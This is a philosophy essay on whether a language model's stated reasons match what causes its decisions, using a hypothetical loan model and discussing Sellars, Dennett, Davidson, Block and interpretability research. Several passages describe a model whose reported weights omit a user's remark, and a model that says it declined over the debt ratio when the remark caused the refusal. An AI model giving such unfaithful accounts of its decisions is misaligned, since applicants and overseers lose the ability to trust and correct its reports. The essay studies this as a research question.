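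Even if the same network makes decisions and reports on them, its reports may not be self-knowledge, because the reporting circuit could be unconnected to anything else the network does. A better test is whether the model can use what it reports. Suppose it reports that a user's remark weighed heavily in its decision to refuse a loan. If this is self-knowledge, the model should also be able to predict that it would have approved the loan without the remark, and to discount the remark when asked to judge the figures alone. If it can do neither, its report is more like a gauge reading, even if the report is correct. This fits Sellars's view that making a report requires having a concept, which means knowing what follows from it.

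Training could also create a connection that was not there before. At the end of his essay, Sellars imagined a philosopher who teaches himself to report his experience in terms of a future scientific theory, then wrongly concludes that he had been aware of the theory's objects all along. A researcher who trains a model to describe its features could make the same mistake. Before training, Qwen3-8B could hardly ever report what a hint had done, so its later success does not show that it already had this knowledge about itself, which it may have acquired through training.

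### What the trained words mean

The reports in these experiments mostly use words that already have ordinary meanings. Suppose trainers reward a model for saying "debt" whenever a certain feature is active, then find that the feature responds to heavy rucksacks as well as debt. When the model reads a story about a hiker with a heavy rucksack, it reports "debt". If the trainers call this a mistake and relabel the feature "burdens", "debt" has kept its ordinary meaning, which they used to correct the label. If they insist that the report was right because the feature was active, "debt" has become a name for the feature.

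In Li and colleagues' training, words keep their ordinary meaning, because a description of a feature is correct only if it fits the texts that activate the feature. Someone who knew English but nothing about networks could check the description "city names" against those texts. So these reports still apply existing concepts, rather than successor concepts, to a new subject, the network's features, much as Jones applied the vocabulary of speech to episodes nobody could hear.

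"Risk" could change its meaning more gradually. A lender who calls an applicant a risk expects a greater chance of loss, so would charge more interest or ask for a guarantor. A trained model might say "the risk was high" whenever a feature was active and draw none of these conclusions. The word would then keep its connection with the feature but lose most of its connections with other words, which on Sellars's account give a word its meaning. Conversely, "risk" would have a successor concept if the feature predicted losses better than lenders' judgments of risk did and lenders began to set interest rates by it.

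### A loan model that states its weights

Suppose a lender trains a loan model by Plunkett and colleagues' method. The model adds up the weights of whatever applies to an applicant and declines if the total is −70 or lower. When asked, it reports its weights correctly except for one:

| Consideration | Weight in decisions | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio over the limit | −60 | −60 |
| Past default | −40 | −40 |
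| Long-term job | +20 | +20 |
| Existing customer | +10 | +10 |
| User says they would decline | −30 | 0 |

The two columns correlate at 0.92, better than any result in the experiments, yet the report omits the cause an applicant would most want to know about. A report can therefore have high average accuracy and still be false in the way that matters in version B.

If only the ratio and the remark apply to the applicant, the total is −90 and the model declines. The total would be −60 without the remark and −30 with the ratio under the limit, so the model would approve in either case. This is the form of version C in which both causes were needed. Someone relying on the reported weights would calculate −60 and expect an approval, so this one refusal shows that the report is wrong. But if the applicant also had a past default, the reported weights would total −100 and correctly predict the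 refusal, so nobody would notice the omission.

Plunkett and colleagues' procedure would not have uncovered the remark's influence, because they asked about five known attributes and discarded answers that left any out or invented others. The lender would have to think of the remark first, then ask specifically whether it mattered, as in Li and colleagues' hint task.

Suppose the lender does so, and further training leads the model to report −30. To check whether the report reflects the weight the model actually uses, the lender could train other copies on choices in which the remark counts for 0 or −60, without telling them these figures, and ask each copy for its weights. Their reports should differ to match. Researchers could then weaken the remark's influence inside the model that reports −30. If its verdict changes to an approval but it still reports −30, it has probably learned the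 figure separately from whatever makes the decision.

Even a model that passed would report that the remark counted against the applicant, which is an ordinary reason. A mechanistic report would be something like "activity at the remark's last token raised the refusal features in layer 40." The applicant would then have to ask what that meant, and the useful answer would be that the model declined partly because the user said they would.

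## The objections that reasons are fixed by behaviour or by norms

An ordinary reason can be useful to an applicant even if it mentions no features or layers. Some philosophers think this is because reasons are not the kind of thing anyone could find inside a network. They defend independence, the view that findings about circuits can neither confirm a reason nor replace it. One main argument for this view is that a pattern of behaviour is enough to make a reason-explanation true. The other is that people who give a reason take responsibility for a decision, which they don't do by describing a mechanism.

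### Reasons as part of the best explanation

Interpretationists think that a system has a belief, a goal or a reason if attributing it is part of the best explanation of what the system does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to cases in which a language model makes up a new name for a new thing. If models could only pass on meanings from text that people had written, as a photocopier does, it would be hard to explain how the new name refers to anything. This is easier to explain if the model intended the name to refer to that thing, and interpretationists can attribute that intention without examining the network. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, even very simple creatures can have beliefs and goals.

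Applied to reasons, the argument runs:

1. A system has a certain reason for what it does if and only if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes that reason to it.
2. Systems with different internals can behave in exactly the same way.
3. If two systems behave in the same way, the same explanation is best for both.
4. So two systems can have the same reason without sharing any type of internal state.
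5. So no type of internal state is the reason.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a particular refusal could still be identical with a particular computation, and within one model a single type of state might fill the role every time. Anyone who thinks that mechanisms realise reasons already accepts that different systems can realise the same reason in different ways. The first premise is more radical. It implies that once we know how a model would behave in every situation, nothing we learned about its internals could change what we should conclude about its reasons.

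The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version that they call objective interpretationism. Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates, which exist if they are part of the best theory of the geological evidence. Similarly, a model has beliefs if they are part of the best theory of its behaviour. This standard is less demanding than that of Goldstein and Levinstein, who consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act. But the comparison with plates may weaken the first premise. A theory of plates that fitted all the surface evidence would still be in doubt if earthquake waves showed that nothing was moving underneath. If beliefs are like plates, evidence from inside the network should count too.

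### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains how behaviour could make such attributions true. He printed ten rows of ninety dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, then added random errors. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is shorter, unless there are too many exceptions. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

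By this test, a reason can be a real pattern in a model's verdicts. Suppose a lender wants to record the verdicts on 1,000 applications. A full list takes 1,000 bits, one for each verdict. If the model declined whenever the ratio was over the limit, with 20 exceptions, the lender could record the rule and the exceptions instead. Identifying one application in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take about 200. Even if the rule takes another 200, the total is less than half the length of the full list.

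Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. Applying this rule predicts the grid perfectly. One could also build a chess-playing computer from the moving shapes that the rule produces, on a grid of some 10 trillion cells. Someone who knew this could predict the next shapes by working out White's best move, which is much faster but occasionally wrong. Similarly, people who use a language model could in principle calculate its verdict from the weights, but a lender who knows that the model keeps to the limit can predict the verdict with one division.

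Dennett holds that finding such a pattern is also finding a cause. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a different crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts this better than its colour does. Interpretationists can therefore accept Davidson's point that a true "because" needs a cause. They can also tell version A of the loan case from version B, because different edits change the verdict in each.

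Fodor expected the pattern in people's behaviour to come from a matching pattern of structures in the brain, blurred by noise. Dennett replied by making his stripes differently. He scattered dots around five centres, then repeatedly picked a few neighbouring dots and gave them all the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp stripes appeared, although nothing in the process specified where the edges should be. A network might likewise keep to the lending limit because of many small tendencies, without any state that represents the ratio. Dennett admits that a close look at the edges can show which process made the stripes, but he thinks it can be rational to ignore this and use the simplest description.

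Dennett also thinks that two conflicting descriptions can be equally good. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she will do, and each treats their own failed predictions as noise. If both succeed equally often in the long run, he thinks there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs she really has, even if only Brown predicted that she would kill herself. Davidson had compared rival interpretations with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature different numbers. Brown's and Jones's descriptions differ more than the two scales do, because they sometimes predict different events.

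Something similar could happen with a loan model. One lender might say that the model keeps to the limit but occasionally gives in to users, while another says that it tries to agree with users, who mostly keep to the limit themselves. Each account might predict 930 of the 1,000 verdicts and fail on a different 70. Dennett would allow that neither lender is wrong, but only if Fodor is wrong about where the pattern comes from. If researchers found that one state carried the ratio to the verdict in nearly every case, and that the user's opinion had almost no effect inside the network, they would have good reason to prefer the first lender's account. Whether there is a deeper fact is therefore partly an empirical question about the model.

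### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagined that programmers had listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, so that a machine could reply by finding the conversation so far and reading out the next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything a person might type, but Block thought that all the intelligence was the programmers'. He used the term psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. This view allows other minds to work differently from ours. Block thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but made inferences by different methods.

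Internal causes also help determine what someone is doing. In an example from MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), the same movements would be throwing if they had one mental cause, but a dance to get ants off if they had another.

Pelczar takes the opposite side in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. In his version of the machine, a computer with a vast set of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. It looks up the signals from the senses in one column, reads the signals for the muscles from the next, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The body would behave exactly as before. Pelczar argues that a brain's internal wiring makes no difference to cognition, so the spreadsheets would support the same beliefs as the brain did.

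It is hard to know how far to trust intuitions about such a machine, because its table would be too large to exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a table for loans could exist. If payments and income are whole numbers below 10,000 and the user's remark is either present or absent, there are 200 million possible applications. At one bit per verdict, the table would take 25 megabytes.

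Suppose someone fills in this table according to version A. The verdicts can be compressed from 25 megabytes to a one-line rule, so the ratio is a real pattern in them. The table would have given an approval if the applicant's payments had been 1,200, and in that sense the ratio made the difference. But no entry affects any other, and nothing in the machine applies the limit. To raise the limit from 40% to 60%, someone would have to change about 20 million entries, whereas in a program that calculated the ratio they might change one number. The regularity came from whoever filled in the table. Few people would say that a printed tax table has a reason for listing more tax beside a higher income.

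The table therefore counts against the first premise, unless one accepts Pelczar's conclusion. It does not support type identity, because Block rules out one kind of mechanism and leaves many others open.

### Two models with the same verdicts

The argument from different internals is strongest when the models differ in procedure. Suppose one loan model divides payments by income and compares the result with 0.4, while another multiplies income by 0.4 and checks whether the payments are larger. For the original applicant, the first gets 0.52 and the second compares 2,080 with 1,600. The two models agree about every applicant who has an income, although the second never calculates the ratio. It would be pedantic to deny that both decline the applicant because the debt is too high for the income.

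A different pair of models is a harder case. The remark-first model declines if the user says they would decline, and considers the ratio only if there is no such remark. The ratio-first model declines if the ratio is over the limit, and considers the remark only if it isn't. Both approve an applicant only when the ratio is within the limit and there is no remark, as version C does when either cause is enough. You therefore could not tell the two models apart by editing the application or the conversation.

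Now both models receive the original application, with a ratio of 52% and the remark. The remark-first model declines without considering the ratio. If it then writes that it declined because the ratio was over the limit, the explanation is false, although it would be true if the ratio-first model wrote it.

An interpretationist could say that there is no fact about which consideration was responsible, since the same explanation fits both models' behaviour. But an intervention would reveal such a fact. Researchers could disable the path from the remark and hold everything else inside the network as it was during the original run. The remark-first model would then approve, because its path from the ratio was inactive in that run, while the ratio-first model would still decline.

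In a real transformer, many paths run in parallel, so neither check has to come first. However, one path can suppress another, as the components for familiar names suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. A response to the user's remark might suppress the path from the ratio in the same way. The interpretationist could try to count the results of such interventions as behaviour, but would then have to give up the claim that internals are irrelevant.

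### Behavioural tests across contexts

Friedman and Duede also put behaviour first, but their argument does not depend on reasons being patterns of behaviour. They argue that researchers cannot tell what an internal state does until they have seen how the whole system behaves in varied conditions, which they call its ecological context. In their example from neuroscience, weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark with an electric field, and change their signals when another fish's field interferes. Experimenters first studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They then observed the fish catching prey and learned that such broad signals were mostly communication, whereas prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

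Friedman and Duede see a similar problem in research on whether models have intentions. When a model planned to end a line of verse with "hat", the alternative "cat" still somewhat influenced how it wrote the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model was not committed to "hat" as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that keeps a Plan B available. The activations alone fit both a lack of commitment and a commitment with a backup. Seeing what the model does when something rules out "hat" halfway through the line would help distinguish the two.

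They recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The original application is not a severe test of whether a loan model keeps to the limit, because a model that copies the user's opinion would also decline it. A better test would use ten applications for which the user's opinion and the limit support opposite decisions. A model that copied the user would get all ten wrong, and one that guessed would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

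Friedman and Duede would also vary the model's training and instructions, its tools, and how much of the conversation it can draw on. They cite Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices also shifted. The reasons that explain a loan model's first verdict may therefore not explain its fiftieth in a long conversation.

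All this supports doing behavioural research before and alongside mechanistic research, but not instead of it, because the remark-first and ratio-first models would get identical results on every behavioural test, however severe. With the electric fish, too, the behaviour mattered because it led researchers to a mechanism.

### The space of reasons

The normative argument starts from what people do when they give reasons. For Sellars, to call something knowledge is to place it in the space of reasons, where people can ask one another to justify what they say. Applied to successor concepts, the argument is:

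1. Someone who gives a reason for a decision takes on a commitment to justify it.
2. Someone who gives a mechanistic description of how the decision came about takes on no such commitment.
3. A successor concept has to do the work of the concept it replaces.
4. So mechanistic concepts cannot succeed the concept of a reason.

A lender who writes, "We declined because your debt payments are 52% of your income," is committed to declining a similar applicant with the same ratio, unless something else distinguishes them. If the applicant proves that her income is 6,000, not 4,000, the ratio is under 35%, and the lender has to withdraw the reason or find another. A researcher who reports that certain features raised the probability of "Declined" also has to defend that report. But she doesn't have to defend the refusal, and her report could be just as true if the refusal was a mistake.

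The first premise is true of people giving their own reasons, but not of people attributing reasons to someone else. A critic can say that Othello killed Desdemona because he thought her unfaithful without justifying the killing. Similarly, a researcher who says that a model declined because of the user's remark is not claiming that it should have. The argument as it stands therefore does not cover this descriptive use of reasons.

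### Davidson on laws and rationality

Davidson's position, *anomalous monism*, implies that norms matter even to the descriptive use. He set it out in "Mental Events" (1970):

1. Some mental events cause physical events.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers them under some description.
3. No strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.
4. So a mental event that causes a physical one must also have a physical description, under which a law covers it. It is therefore a physical event.

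The events are therefore identical, but no laws translate one vocabulary into the other. Brandom (2006), in *Two Cultures, Two Philosophical Tasks, Two Tables*, finds a similar view in Sellars more than a decade earlier.

Davidson held the third premise because he thought rationality governs how we attribute beliefs and goals. We attribute them together, looking for a set that makes reasonable sense of what someone says and does. Suppose researchers propose that a loan model takes the ratio to be over the limit whenever a certain quantity exceeds 5. In one case, the quantity is 7, but the model writes that the payments are well within the limit, approves the loan, and says that the payments could rise further. We would probably give up the rule in this case and say that the model took the ratio to be acceptable. The network's arithmetic does not require its states to make sense together in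 this way.

For language models, the second premise is unusually easy to accept at the level of calculation, since the same weights, input and random choices give the same output if the software works as designed. Much of interpretability research is compatible with the third premise. A map that predicts 92% of swaps between applications is not a strict law, and would not be one even if it scored perfectly on 200 pairs. Biologists also work without strict laws. Davidson's argument therefore rules out defining a reason in mechanistic terms, but it does not rule out a mechanistic concept that can be used to predict and correct reason-explanations most of the time.

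### Churchland's reply

In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland rejected the claim that norms make talk of reasons special. The generalisations of folk psychology rely on logical relations, as when people who believe that p, and that q follows from p, usually believe q. He argued that this does not make them norms, just as the gas law is not a norm for gases because it relies on arithmetical relations between numbers. In his view, folk psychology has a normative side because we value most of the patterns it describes, though not all of them. For example, people are usually shattered when they learn that something they desperately wanted will not happen, but this is not a standard they ought to meet.

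If Churchland is right, people could attach norms to a successor theory as they have to this one. A lender could supply the norms, as it does now, by valuing one kind of path from the application to the verdict, criticising another, and having developers train the model accordingly.

This is a good reply to the claim that only talk about reasons can have norms attached to it. It is less clearly a reply to Davidson, who thought that norms help determine which beliefs someone has. A version of this problem arises in interpretability. If a "debt" feature also responds to heavy rucksacks, researchers have to decide whether it misrepresents rucksacks as debt or represents burdens in general. Misrepresentation involves a standard of correctness, which some philosophers try to derive from what the feature did that caused training to preserve it. If that works, Churchland can describe the feature's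 content without assuming a norm. Otherwise, the mechanistic description meant to replace reasons itself depends on norms.

### McDowell's criticism of Sellars

The philosopher John McDowell thinks Sellars's attempt to reconcile reasons with science rested on a mistake. Valencia (2025), in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World*, explains that Sellars thought norms could not be reduced to non-normative facts, but believed that human rationality had its causes in the world that science describes. McDowell calls this scientism because it equates nature with what science describes. In his view, people acquire a "second nature" when they learn, through upbringing and language, to recognise and respond to reasons. This ability is part of nature too, although explaining it in terms of reasons is different from explaining it scientifically.

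Brandom points out that Sellars limited his principle that science is the measure of what exists to describing and explaining, which leaves norms outside it. McDowell objects that Sellars still relied on a world described without norms to explain how thought is answerable to reality. If McDowell is right, a reason-explanation can be legitimate without a counterpart in the network, which removes one motive for looking for a counterpart. His objection does not settle whether a particular stated reason is true. That may depend on what happened inside the network, as the remark-first model illustrates.

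Turbanti (2022), in *Some remarks on the categories of the manifest image*, suggests that even the concept of a person could fit into the scientific image, but only if the categories themselves changed. He contrasts this with an ordinary change of theory, which keeps the same categories. When doctors stopped blaming diseases on miasma and started blaming viruses, for example, they replaced one disease-causing substance with another. Turbanti offers reasons to think a change of categories is possible in principle, but does not claim to have made one. A successor to "commitment" would presumably require this kind of change, and nothing in current interpretability research resembles such a change.

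It is unclear whether a model could have a second nature in McDowell's sense. Training on human writing, followed by correction, is a little like an upbringing. Friedman and Duede discuss a related view called mindshaping, on which people attribute beliefs and goals partly to shape behaviour. Telling a child that she is honest may help make her honest. Developers might similarly describe a model as one that keeps to the lending limit and train it to fit the description. But even successful training might produce the right behaviour without the model recognising anything as a reason.

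### Whether a model commits itself to anything

When a model writes "I declined because the ratio was over the limit", it uses the words a person would use to take responsibility for the decision. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if people produced such replies, we would assume they wanted to cooperate and believed what they wrote. He asks whether we should assume the same of a model.

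On the role-play view, which Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023, a chatbot produces what a certain character would say, usually a helpful assistant. The reasons it gives belong to that character, as jealousy belongs to Othello and not to the actor. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object and answer questions about it. A person who plays honestly chooses an object at the start. But if the user has the chatbot generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its previous answers, so it had apparently not committed itself to one.

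One could try this on the loan model by asking it to explain the same refusal 20 times. If it cites the ratio 11 times and a short employment history 9 times, the character had no settled reason when it declined, or at least the explanations do not report one. If it cites the ratio every time, the character could have had a settled reason, or the model could just have a habit of citing ratios.

Goldstein and Lederman resist the conclusion that a model's beliefs and goals are only make-believe. They treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Differences in a model's behaviour between conversations would then be no more puzzling than two people disagreeing. Cappelen and Dever, who also attribute beliefs and desires to models, could likewise accept many of the models' statements as sincere.

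The actor comparison also has a weakness, because Othello's jealousy kills no one in the theatre, whereas a loan model's refusal affects a real applicant. If the network represents the character as keeping to the limit, and this representation leads to the refusal, then the character's reason helps cause the refusal, and it would be odd to call that reason fictional just because it belongs to a character. The role-play view is more persuasive about commitment than about causes. A model may withdraw a reason when someone corrects the figures and stay consistent for the rest of the conversation. But in the next conversation, unless someone gives it a record, it cannot remember what it told the last applicant or be held to it.

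Someone other than the model can usually be held to the reason it gives. If a bank's letter gives an applicant's ratio as the reason for declining her, the bank is committed to that reason, whether an employee, a printer or a language model produced the sentence. The normative argument therefore does not require models to take on commitments. It also reveals little about models in particular, since it shows that a practice among the people who use them is irreplaceable.

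### If only the descriptive part has a successor

Mechanistic concepts might be able to replace older ones for describing and predicting what models do, but not for justifying it. In the earlier example, "payments relative to whatever income figure appears in the text" replaced "debt-to-income ratio". If an applicant pays 2,080 a month and gives a yearly income of 48,000, that model approves the application because 2,080 is only 4.3% of 48,000. Only the new concept explains this approval, but the lender needs the older one to say what is wrong with it, because the limit concerns monthly income and the true ratio is 52%.

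Succession would then be right only about explanation, not justification. Even for explanation, the new concept would have to be worth using. Dennett makes this point against Churchland's prediction that neuroscience will replace folk psychology. A more detailed description will always predict more of the noise, but using it may take so much work that people reasonably keep the simpler one, as engineers mostly keep using Newton's mechanics. A lender might use the new concept to investigate errors and the old one for everything else.

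The identity of events could also hold, if it covers only the cause of the refusal and not whether the refusal was right. Contrary to the independence view, researchers could still use circuits to find out whether a stated reason is true, but the view is right that circuits cannot show the reason to be a good one.

Elimination would lose much of its practical force. Even if nothing in the network did enough to count as a belief or a goal, the lender would still owe applicants reasons for its decisions and need to know whether the model's verdicts agreed with them. Suppose the lender raises its limit to 60% tomorrow and forgets to give the model the new limit. The next time the model declines an applicant at 52%, the computation may be the same as today's, but the refusal will be a mistake under the new limit.
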